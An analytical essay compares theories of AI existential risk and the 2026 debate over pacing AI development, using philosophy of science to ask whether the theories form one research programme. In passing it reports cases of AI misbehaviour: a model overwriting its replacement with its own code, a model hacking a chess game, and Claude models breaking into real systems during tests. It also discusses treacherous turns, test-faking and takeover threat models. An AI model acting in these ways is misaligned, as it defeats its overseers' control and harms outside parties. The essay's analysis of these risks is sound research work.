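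| Carlsmith | AI motives and character | Restraint when safety requires it | People can make an AI safer through both its motives and its options |
| Bengio | AI without goals of its own | Proof of safety before building, and international agreements | Goals that nobody chose are the danger, and design can keep them out |
| Structural authors | Measuring and modelling lost influence | Taxes, and less competitive pressure | Institutions serve people largely because they need them |

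Christiano's best-known research is on *scalable oversight*, which means helping people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot check unaided. In 2018 he, Geoffrey Irving and Dario Amodei proposed one such method, in which two AI systems debate a question and a person judges. He founded the Alignment Research Center in 2021. Its researchers have tried to estimate a model's rare failures from its internal workings, because ordinary tests would almost never trigger them. A team there that tested models for dangerous abilities became METR, now an independent evaluator. Christiano became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute in 2024 and joined OpenAI's board in 2026.

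Christiano and Yudkowsky both accept that there will be a first critical try, yet for years Christiano helped companies and officials examine the systems that MIRI wanted nobody to build. This difference makes sense if Christiano believes that weak systems teach people a lot and Yudkowsky doubts it. In 2026, Christiano moved closer to MIRI's policy by calling for an immediate slowdown. That call is consistent with his earlier view of weak systems, because his timelines had become much shorter and learning from those systems takes time.

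Bostrom's proposal for a late pause depends on a similar view about learning. If researchers learn most from the real system, then in an early pause they would use scarce time studying poorer evidence. MIRI would stop much earlier because it thinks people may not survive a mistake with that system.

Carlsmith joined Anthropic to help design Claude's character. The job makes sense only if developers can shape an AI's motives well enough to matter. In one essay, he asks how human-like safe AI motives need to be, and 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists that essay among the critiques of MIRI's book.

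Bengio says he founded LawZero to put safety ahead of commercial imperatives. His announcement, *Introducing LawZero*, cites early warnings, including a model that secretly copied its own code over the version due to replace it and another that hacked a chess game it was losing. LawZero plans to build a guardrail for other companies' agents first, and the announcement names safe agents as a later aim. His 2026 plan for an agent was therefore less of a reversal than his 2025 paper on strictly non-agentic AI suggests. This strengthens the case that avoiding agents was never one of his core commitments.

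The structural authors have the least settled agenda. Critch wants less competitive pressure, and others propose taxes on AI use. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, who wrote about the intelligence curse, want AI to be widely distributed and to strengthen workers instead of replacing them. That runs counter to MIRI's treaty, which would gather chips into monitored sites under a council led by two governments. Scher and colleagues, who proposed the treaty, admit that it creates some risk of authoritarian rule, though they think the present course creates more. That risk is a serious objection for someone whose main fear is that states will stop needing their citizens.

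### One letter, several reasons to sign

In October 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and control it, and until the public strongly supported doing so. Scher and colleagues present their treaty as an example of how such a ban could work in practice. Bengio, who was among the statement's best-known signatories, had also praised Yudkowsky and Soares's book, according to their post on its first anniversary.

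Bengio and MIRI support this policy for different reasons. Bengio considers even a 1 per cent risk unacceptable, while MIRI thinks catastrophe is the most likely result of present methods. They might disagree about when to lift the ban. If LawZero built a large predictor that seemed to satisfy its safety theorem, Bengio could regard the condition as met. MIRI would probably object that nobody had checked the theorem's assumptions in a system that capable.

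The July 2026 letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, had a narrower group of possible signatories. In it, employees of frontier AI companies ask the US government to back international work on the technical tools and institutions that would let people "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They don't ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes this as a request for the means to slow AI if that ever becomes necessary. All the signatories worked at companies building frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), so the absence of Yudkowsky, Soares, Bostrom and Bengio shows nothing about their views.

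Carlsmith signed *Pacing the Frontier*, as did Drago and Laine, both then at the AI company Thinking Machines, according to the first day's list of signatories copied by akrolsmir (2026). Barak signed too, although he expects no sudden "AGI moment", and so did Shah, who argued that coherence theorems do not imply goals. These people disagree about why AI is dangerous, but the wording is compatible with their different views. *Pacing the Frontier* warns that AI may advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it, which is a worry about the systems themselves. It also says that competition keeps every company and country from slowing down alone, which is the premise of the structural accounts.

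The signatories' comments show further motives. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed partly to help make it common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, supported the request but warned that implementing it badly could make things worse. Someone could agree with either of them without holding any particular theory of misalignment.

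MIRI's staff could not sign the letter, but they have studied ways to verify limits on chips and training, which are the kind of tools the letter requests. A government could use the same inspectors for a brief slowdown or for a halt lasting decades. People with different core commitments can therefore support the tools together and postpone their dispute about how to use them.

### Amodei's plan and the replies to it

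Amodei signed the letter and made his own proposal in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) sets out three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators such as METR the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI improves. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei stresses that pacing "does not mean halting model training".

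He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because studying that year's models to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn human psychology. He thinks today's models are informative enough that an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reaches critical capability could greatly reduce the danger. Bostrom favors a late pause for much the same reason. MIRI's staff could accept the comparison with bacteria but reply that today's models might be equally poor guides to a superintelligence.

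Soares replied within days with *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (2026), in which he restates MIRI's forecast and asks why companies that are so worried do not "just stop". He had already accused Amodei of playing down the danger, complaining in a comment quoted in *Alex Amadori's Shortform* that an earlier post by Amodei had five big subsections on positive impact and a single "throwaway line" on loss of control.

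Amodei's second essay, at the end of November, partly answers Soares's question. He calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that people could not build AI safely. He comes close to applying the removal test to his own policy, which depends on alignment being achievable at roughly the present pace. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it.

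Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls Dario's essay a step in the right direction but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try hard to negotiate an international deal, citing MIRI's treaty as one model. If the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing.

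Häggström had compared Amodei's first essay to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver needs to stop. In the second essay, Amodei promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, says he should have written 85 kilometres an hour instead of 50. Bengio also uses the image of a car in fog, but his main research project is to build a guardrail.

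Yudkowsky, Scher and Amodei all expect somebody else to continue if one careful developer stops, but they draw opposing policy conclusions from this. In 2022 Yudkowsky inferred that someone must forcibly stop the others. Scher and colleagues infer that everyone must stop together, while Amodei infers that Anthropic should carry on at a more careful pace. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) instead wants one company to stop first, move its staff to alignment and product work, and resume training if the others do not follow.

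Much of this disagreement is about how long alignment will take. If Amodei's extra year or two is enough, a deal between the United States and China might provide it even without global enforcement, by Scher and colleagues' estimate. If alignment takes decades, as they think it may, only a worldwide agreement would provide enough time. Amodei and MIRI also disagree about China. Amodei stresses how hard it would be to verify compliance by authoritarian states, while MIRI has compiled statements by Chinese officials and prominent figures to show that China wants to cooperate.

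The size of the risk matters less than one might expect. Soares thinks disaster likely, but Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify a halt. Let p be the risk if nobody makes a special effort, h the share of it that a halt would remove, and e the share that ordinary safety work would remove. A halt then lowers the risk further than ordinary safety work by

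p × (h − e).

Suppose a halt would remove nine tenths of the risk. If someone puts the risk at 10 per cent and expects safety work to remove a tenth of it, a halt would leave a 1 per cent risk and safety work would leave 9 per cent, a difference of 8 percentage points. If someone else puts the risk at 90 per cent but expects safety work to remove four fifths of it, a halt would leave 9 per cent and safety work 18 per cent, a difference of 9 points. The two have almost equally strong reasons to support a halt. A call for a halt is therefore better evidence that someone distrusts the alternatives than that they think doom is nearly certain.

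### Other reasons for the same choices

People also choose work they are good at. Longterm Wiki describes MIRI as recruiting researchers with strong backgrounds in mathematics and formal reasoning, and such people might have enjoyed agent foundations whatever they believed about the first critical try. MIRI's later move into policy is better evidence of its beliefs because policy work relied less on those skills. A reader of MIRI's 2024 strategy update asked how confident its staff were that a foundational research organisation could make any difference in policy.

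Money also limits choices. Bengio is starting by retraining existing models partly because building his own at full scale would cost billions, so the order of his projects doesn't show which he thinks most important. In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, a commenter who seems to be on its staff said that MIRI rarely has a fixed budget to divide, and that it decides whether a project is worth doing and then looks for the money. Its spending is therefore a poor guide to its priorities.

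Employers may matter most for the July letter. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that 533 of the 1,134 first-day signatories, or 47 per cent, worked at Anthropic. The company endorsed the letter publicly, and its chief executive had signed it. Nearly a quarter of all signatories withheld their names. Anonymous signatures may be better evidence of conviction, since they could not win an employer's approval, but they don't show which theory the signatory holds.

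People's judgements about what is politically possible can change which policy they support, even if their theory of AI risk stays the same. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist, and they include a version that governments could adopt in stages. Someone who shared all their premises but thought governments would never agree might reasonably work on alignment inside a company.

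An outsider can also read the same conduct in very different ways. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) infers that Anthropic plans to race to the most capable AI it can control, use its lead for alignment research, and then gamble on a pivotal act. Amodei describes the company as seeking a middle way between recklessness and leaving AI to others. When Carlsmith explained his decision to work at Anthropic, he wrote that neither it nor anyone else had an adequate plan for superintelligence, so the decision doesn't show that he trusted the company's plan.

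## One research programme, a looser tradition, or several theories with one name

People with quite different theories of AI risk signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and outsiders often treat everyone who fears an AI catastrophe as a single school. Philosophers of science disagree about how much people's theories must share to count as one school, and some require much less than Lakatos did.

### Three ways for theories to belong together

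Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) led many philosophers to study units larger than a single theory. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historicist Theories of Rationality* explains, such a unit can persist through minor changes, so a historian can tell whether scientists revised it or rejected it.

Lakatos's research programme is the strictest of these categories, because its members must share one hard core and a plan for developing it. Gholson and Barker, in *Kuhn, Lakatos, and Laudan* (1985), illustrate this with the seventeenth-century rivalry between the followers of Descartes and those of Newton. The Cartesians held that bodies act on one another only by contact, and explicitly rejected action at a distance, such as Newton's gravity. Both sides could explain comets and tides, and they borrowed from each other, but nobody could hold both cores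 at once.

The philosopher Larry Laudan proposed a looser unit, the *research tradition*, in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977). It is a family of theories that share a set of methods and an *ontology*, or view of what kinds of thing exist, but may contradict one another. In the second quarter of the nineteenth century, for example, every theory of light treated it as a wave in an elastic solid called the aether, and physicists applied the mechanics of ordinary solids to it. Yet Augustin Fresnel supposed that the aether was denser in glass than in air and equally elastic in both, while James MacCullagh and Franz Neumann supposed that it was equally dense in both and differed in elasticity.

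Laudan also allows the shared commitments to change. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith notes in the lecture slides *WITT 2020 slides 14 Frameworks* (2020) that the core never changes in Lakatos's account, while in Laudan's, ideas can move in and out of it, and a later theory may sometimes have to retreat and cover less than an earlier one. A tradition's problems largely hold it together. According to a summary of Laudan's theses in *In Praise of Truth and Substantive Rationality*, the tradition sets and ranks the problems, and a theory gains credit for solving them and loses credit for creating new ones.

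Ludwig Wittgenstein's *family resemblance* is a weaker requirement still. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he looks for something common to everything people call a game and finds nothing. Many games have winners, but a child's game of throwing a ball at a wall does not. Many need skill, but some need only luck. In the smallest case of family resemblance, one member has features A and B, a second has B and C, and a third has A and C. Each pair shares a feature, but no feature belongs to all three.

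The history of astronomy comes close to this pattern. Gholson and Barker report that nobody has found one core principle that Copernicus, Kepler, Galileo and Newton all accepted, though any two of them shared some principle. Copernicus and Galileo, for instance, thought the planets move in circles, while Kepler and Newton thought they move in ellipses. All four thought the Earth goes round the Sun, but that claim alone hardly predicts where a planet will appear on a given night, and they also disagreed about what keeps the planets in their orbits.

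Gholson and Barker use this case to support Laudan's account of research traditions, but it could support Wittgenstein's idea of family resemblance equally well. Laudan requires rival theories in a tradition to share an ontology and methods at any given time, whereas two members of a Wittgensteinian family may be connected only through their resemblances to other members.

### Earlier maps of the arguments

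Richard Ngo tried to separate the arguments in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019), after a conference where the variety of people's reasons surprised him. He had taken them for facets of one idea, and now counted at least six arguments, any of which someone could believe while rejecting the others:

- An AI that maximises almost any goal will seize control.
- Nobody knows how to give an AI the goal they intend.
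- AI built with ordinary methods will come to dominate the economy, and competition will leave no time to align it.
- No human being would stay trustworthy with absolute power over the long term.
- People will misuse AI or make disastrous mistakes with it.
- AI will have such large effects that guiding it is worth the effort.

The last argument has a stronger version, in which humans become the second most intelligent species and lose control of their future to the most intelligent one, unless they find a reliable way to prevent it. Ngo originally found six arguments in the literature, but later added a note to the post describing the first three and this stronger version as facets of one "second species" argument. Ngo also no longer counts the fourth as an AI safety problem.

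*A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019), which Tom Adamczewski published four months after Ngo's post, traced how the arguments had changed. Bostrom's book had concluded that existential catastrophe was likely from the alignment problem and a sudden jump in capability. Christiano and Grace dropped the jump but kept the alignment problem. Other writers dropped both and worried about misuse, war between great powers, or competition that erodes human values. Adamczewski often could not tell which argument motivated people in the field.

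Such a shift can happen without anyone changing their mind. One commenter on the essay pointed out that some people in 2010 surely thought the main danger was bad people using AI. They may have joined the group between then and 2019.

*Threat Model Literature Review* (2022), by DeepMind's alignment team, sorts ten accounts of how misaligned AI could cause an existential catastrophe. It distinguishes two possible technical causes, bad feedback from developers during training and a learned goal that goes wrong outside training. It also distinguishes two paths to disaster, one through a system that seeks power and the other through interactions among many systems that people depend on and can't easily stop.

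Five of the ten accounts in the review combine a power-seeking system with both causes, bad feedback and goals that go wrong outside training. These are the accounts by Carlsmith, Ngo, Rohin Shah and Ajeya Cotra, and Christiano's story about influence-seeking. Another three combine a power-seeking system with one of the causes. The other two, Critch's account and Christiano's story about measurable goals, involve interacting systems. Both start from bad feedback, so none of the ten describes interacting systems whose goals go wrong outside training.

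The map seems to show strong agreement on power-seeking, but the review covered only misaligned AI, so accounts that do without misalignment had little chance of appearing in it. Within that scope, the map understates the agreement in one respect. The reviewers thought Christiano had imagined power-seeking in his story about measurable goals too, but they analysed a version without it, partly because that version differed most from the other accounts. If they had followed Christiano, nine of the ten would involve power-seeking.

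In *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022), eight members of that team rated all 43 items of Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*. They largely agreed that an unaligned superintelligence could easily take over and that some problems first appear in dangerous conditions, but they largely rejected the need for a pivotal act. They were most divided on questions including whether capabilities generalise further than alignment, whether many problems appear only above some level of intelligence, and whether fast gains would break many safeguards at once.

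Those divisive items are close to what MIRI cannot give up, so eight people on one safety team did not share MIRI's core commitments. They often agreed with an item as Yudkowsky stated it but disagreed about how much danger it implied. Several accepted the item about the first critical try in this way, and two of them called it misleading. The organiser later wished that someone would repeat the survey with separate scores for each statement and its implications. Counting the statements that people accept can therefore greatly exaggerate how much they agree.

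### Is there a claim that all six hold fixed?

A common hard core would have to be a claim that all six cases include and would fail without. The table lists the best candidates.

| Claim | Who includes it | Who could not do without it |
|---|---|---|
| AI may come to exceed human control | All six | All six |
| Competition makes it hard for anyone to stop alone | All six, though Bostrom's 2014 argument works with a single project | Critch |
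| Agents with many different goals have reason to seek power | All but the structural authors | MIRI and Carlsmith, and Bostrom for his route to extinction |
| Alignment achieved in weak systems may not last in strong ones | MIRI and, with less confidence, Christiano, Carlsmith and Bengio | MIRI |
| Institutions serve people largely because they need them | Mainly the structural authors | Kulveit and colleagues |

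Only the claim at the top passes, and it resembles the belief that the Earth goes round the Sun. Anyone who denied it would not be a proponent of AI existential risk, so it almost restates the conclusion the theories are meant to support. The claim about competition has more content, and nearly all proponents accept it, but most could give it up and still have a case. Yudkowsky, for example, thinks that having to align a superintelligence on the first critical try would endanger humanity even if nobody were in a hurry.

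The best case for a single programme starts from a richer claim, close to Ngo's second-species argument, that control of the world passes to whoever or whatever is most capable unless something prevents it. This claim can support all six cases. For example, a superintelligence could take control by outwitting people, and an obedient workforce of machines could leave people with nothing to bargain with. The claim also suggests a research plan of the kind Lakatos wanted, in which researchers would list everything that now keeps people in control, such as the off switch, the need for human workers and the rivalry between great powers, and ask how advanced AI could remove each.

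This is a good description of what many researchers do, but "unless something prevents it" leaves open which protections will fail and why. A theory has to specify this to predict anything, and the six cases give different answers. Newton's laws also needed auxiliary assumptions, but an astronomer could use them to calculate exactly how strongly one body of known mass would pull on another. The claim also doesn't separate proponents from their critics. Barnett, who rejects MIRI's argument, also expects AI systems to gradually take over much of the world's wealth and power.

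A stronger claim would be that catastrophe is the default result unless people make a great effort to avoid it. In an interview with Shah, who leads alignment research at Google DeepMind, Wiblin writes that most people working on AI safety expect AI to end up with catastrophically different goals without such an effort. Shah knows of no "particularly compelling argument" that this happens by default, but finds it plausible enough to justify a lot of work. If that claim were the hard core, Shah would be outside the programme, even though he has worked on AI safety since 2017.

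### Refuting one core at a time

The six cases for AI risk do not depend on a shared core in the way that theories in a physics research programme do. When physicists give up the core of a programme, every theory built on it fails. Without the law of gravitation, for example, Newton's accounts of the Moon, the tides and the comets would all have failed.

Suppose researchers proved that an AI that behaves well in safe conditions will reliably keep behaving well once it could defeat humanity. Or suppose companies and governments found a way to agree on limits to AI and enforce them.

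| Case | If good behaviour reliably lasts | If rivals can agree on limits and enforce them |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Loses its main reason to expect extinction | The technical problem remains, with more time to solve it |
| Bostrom | Loses the treacherous turn, keeps the claim that superintelligence will shape the future | The problem of goals remains |
| Christiano | Loses hidden influence-seekers, keeps AI that developers train on poor measures | The danger falls a lot, because people have time to learn |
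| Carlsmith | His estimate falls sharply | His estimate falls, because fewer developers take the risk |
| Bengio | Loses much of the case for loss of control, keeps misuse | He gets time to build his alternative |
| Structural authors | Their case survives and may get stronger | Critch's disasters stop early, and people have a better chance of keeping their influence |

The proof about good behaviour would help a lot, but less than it seems to. It would rule out goals that go wrong outside training, but not bad feedback. A system that has learned to hide crimes from the police chief, and looks well behaved to everyone who checks, would reliably go on hiding them. Two of the ten accounts in DeepMind's review, by Soares and Evan Hubinger, depend mainly on goals that go wrong outside training, so they would fail. The three that start from bad feedback alone would be unaffected, and the five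 that use both causes would be weaker.

In Carlsmith's estimate, the proof would mainly lower the probability that building an aligned system is much harder than building one that merely looks aligned. If that probability fell from 40 per cent to 4 per cent and nothing else changed, his overall risk estimate would fall from 5.1 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

Structural authors might become more worried if people could trust AI to behave, because people would then have one less reason to keep human managers, officials and soldiers, and might hand their work to AI sooner. The objection that an aligned AI would keep its owner in control applies to Critch's theory whether or not it is combined with MIRI's.

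Neither discovery would defeat all six cases. Only the discovery that AI cannot become much more capable than people at anything that brings power would do so, and it would also refute the thin claim at the top of the earlier table. After the progress of 2026, few researchers would expect that discovery.

### How the camps read the break-ins of 2026

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration gave the models internet access. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real. It found no attempt at concealment. Meta and Google also confirmed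 that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

MIRI and Christiano have both mentioned recent incidents, but the readings below are inferences from each theory, not reports of what its proponents have said.

MIRI can point out that developers tried to make these models safe and that the models still did harm in conditions the developers had not foreseen. Christiano can say the same, and add that the failures were small, visible and open to study, the kind he expects people to learn from. Bostrom's treacherous turn fits these failures less well than Garfinkel's suggestion that people will meet weak versions of the problem first, because the models neither hid what they did nor waited until they could win.

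By Carlsmith's standards, the models gained unintended access, but they did so to complete the task and didn't try to keep it. Bengio could argue that a separate guardrail that estimated how likely the target was to be real might have stopped them. The incidents are weaker evidence for the worry about goals that nobody chose, because the testers had asked the models to break into a system. An author who emphasises structural causes would point out that similar incidents happened at three competing companies, so replacing any one of them would have changed little. Someone else could attribute the pattern to the companies' similar training methods.

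Each camp can thus explain the incidents, which means that the incidents do little to decide between them. How much should they raise anyone's confidence? If H is a theory and E is the evidence, then before E is known,

P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not E) × P(not E).

Suppose someone thought a theory 80 per cent likely to be true and such incidents 90 per cent likely to happen within a year. If the incidents raise their confidence in the theory to 82 per cent, a year without any should have lowered it to 62 per cent. Because they already expected the incidents, seeing them should raise their confidence much less than a year without them would have lowered it.

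This rule is a problem for anyone who treats good behaviour by weak systems as uninformative. If a year without incidents would have left the 80 per cent figure unchanged, the incidents must leave it unchanged too. Collier accused Yudkowsky and Soares of something similar in 2025, writing that their thesis seemed "selectively permeable to evidence". Their best defence is that incidents can support one part of the theory without supporting another. The break-ins are evidence that current training leaves dangerous flaws, but they are little evidence about whether a system that could defeat humanity would hide its intentions. On that question, MIRI should treat good and bad news from weak systems alike.

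People had already drawn opposite conclusions from the smoother progress that preceded the incidents. The April post at the centre of *reevaluating agi ruin in 2026* accepts most of Yudkowsky's list but concludes that four years of progress had fit Christiano's predictions better. One commenter replied that danger may behave like ReLU, a function that stays at zero until its input turns positive. If AI starts at −50 and gains one unit a month, everyone sees steady progress and no danger for fifty months. The commenter imagined two successive models that seem harmless, a third that is probably all right, and a fourth that fakes its tests, even though the last step in capability is no larger than the others.

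Evidence about whether models hide their plans would distinguish the theories better than further break-ins would. If researchers repeatedly caught models hiding a plan across several tests, that would strongly support the worry raised by MIRI and in Bostrom's 2014 book. If models kept failing openly as they became more capable, that would support Christiano's hope of learning from failures. Neither result would count for or against the structural theories.

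### A tradition with relatives

Laudan's model fits the five cases about misaligned AI best. The cases share an ontology in which AI systems can have goals, understand their situation and mislead the people who supervise them. They also share methods, such as imagining how a clever system would respond to a safeguard, and problems, such as how to tell an honest system from a deceptive one and whether what works on weak systems will work on strong ones. MIRI and Christiano contradict each other within this framework, as Fresnel and MacCullagh did, but still understand each other well enough to list their disagreements one by one.

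The core has also changed, as Laudan allows. Ngo noted in 2019 that researchers had become less concerned with AI that rewrites itself and more concerned with goals that arise in training, and had begun to criticise coherence arguments. Bostrom's current case is narrower than the one he made in 2014, which in Lakatos's terms raises the question of whether the programme was degenerating. For Laudan, a retreat can be sensible if it leaves a theory with fewer problems.

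Godfrey-Smith's slides also distinguish accepting a theory, which means treating it as true, from pursuing it, which means deciding to work on it. This distinction explains Shah's position, since he pursues the idea that misalignment could be catastrophic without accepting that it will be by default. Lakatos's model does not easily accommodate him, but a tradition can include many people like him.

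In the comparison with light, every member of the tradition believed in an elastic aether, which physicists later gave up. The five could likewise be wrong about agents with goals, even though they agree.

Structural authors belong only partly to this tradition. They share its concern with permanent loss of human control, and several work closely with its members, but their arguments don't depend on its deceptive agents or technical problems. Their relation to it is better described as a family resemblance. Critch's account overlaps with Christiano's story about measurable goals, because in both, competition keeps people from opting out. Kulveit's overlaps with Bengio's fear of dictatorship, since both describe rulers who no longer need the people they rule. MIRI's and Kulveit's accounts share little beyond the thin claim and a belief that nobody can easily stop alone.

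Calling all six cases a Wittgensteinian family is accurate, but it misses how much more closely the five resemble one another. It also makes it hard to decide which cases to exclude, since AI-assisted cyberwar resembles misuse, and misuse resembles Bengio's case. Lakatos's stricter model works well within MIRI, whose staff have kept one technical claim for many years while changing their strategy, examples and view of how AI will be built.

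### When may one argument borrow another's support?

Ngo thought the number of arguments was itself weak evidence against them. If people in a field keep their conclusion while their reasons change, they may have wanted the conclusion all along. An early contributor to the field thought this unfair because many of the supposedly new arguments had appeared in early discussions, with less emphasis. Ngo replied that he had meant the field as a whole. If newcomers had rejected the old arguments and found others, or if the original proponents had changed their minds, the old arguments were probably weaker than he had thought, but a change of emphasis alone would not suggest this.

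Ngo also gave the best reply to his own worry, crediting it to the researcher Beth Barnes. Before anyone had built a nuclear weapon, people could have feared that someone would use one deliberately, that one would go off by accident, that the chain reaction would be much larger than expected, or that such weapons would destabilise politics. A 1930s movement against nuclear weapons might have been as divided in its reasons as AI safety is now, but its concern would still have been justified. Physicists later ruled out the worst version of the chain-reaction fear, in which a bomb sets fire to the atmosphere, but the other three fears remained as reasonable as before.

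The reply holds when the routes to disaster are independent. If there are n of them, each with probability p, the chance that at least one happens is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Three independent routes with a 10 per cent chance each give about 27 per cent.

It fails when the routes depend on the same assumption. Let s be the probability that the assumption is true and q the chance of each route if it is, with no chance of any of them otherwise. The total is then

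s × [1 − (1 − q)ⁿ].

If s is 20 per cent and q is 50 per cent, each route alone still has a 10 per cent chance. But three routes together have only a 17.5 per cent chance, and adding more routes could never raise the total above 20 per cent.

Most of the arguments about misaligned AI are of this second kind. They all rely on instrumental convergence, so they are all weaker if Thorstad is right that agents with goals would rarely seek power over humanity. Counting MIRI, Bostrom, Christiano, Carlsmith and Bengio as five separate reasons to worry would therefore greatly exaggerate the support for their conclusion. Ngo's second thoughts about his own list also suggest this.

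The structural argument is much closer to being independent of these, because it applies even if AI does what its owners want. Someone who puts the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI at 10 per cent, and the chance of permanent disempowerment at 10 per cent if that doesn't happen, should put the total risk at 19 per cent. But both estimates depend on people responding badly, so good evidence that governments can act in time would lower both.

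A shared name makes it easy to overlook these differences. The break-ins of 2026 are evidence about how AI agents behave, and a fall in labour's share of income is evidence about whether governments will go on needing workers. Neither is much help in answering the other question, so an advocate who presents both as proof of "AI risk" makes each argument look better supported than it is. The shared name can also make a risk seem more serious than its own argument shows. Adamczewski found that the newer arguments tended to be less detailed than Bostrom's, and that the risks unrelated to alignment were rarely existential in scale. Kulveit and colleagues have since made a detailed case for one such risk, but a writer who moves from job losses to extinction in a sentence still relies on an argument about a different risk.

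Because these theories share a name, doubt about one can spread to the others. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the fundamental danger is the power that superintelligence would give people, including easier access to dangerous technologies, whether or not an AI goes rogue. Many people find rogue AI implausible, and he thinks this has led them to dismiss existential risk altogether, which is a mistake if the risk can arise without rogue AI.

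Even fully independent routes do not support the same remedy. In discussing MIRI, Collier argues that mildly different stories of takeover call for substantially different research and policy. Suppose a government eliminated one of the three 10 per cent routes by putting a few officials in control of all advanced AI. The total risk would fall from 27 per cent to 19. But if one of the remaining routes is a permanent dictatorship, and the policy doubles its chance to 20 per cent, the total would be 28 per cent, slightly higher than if the government had done nothing.
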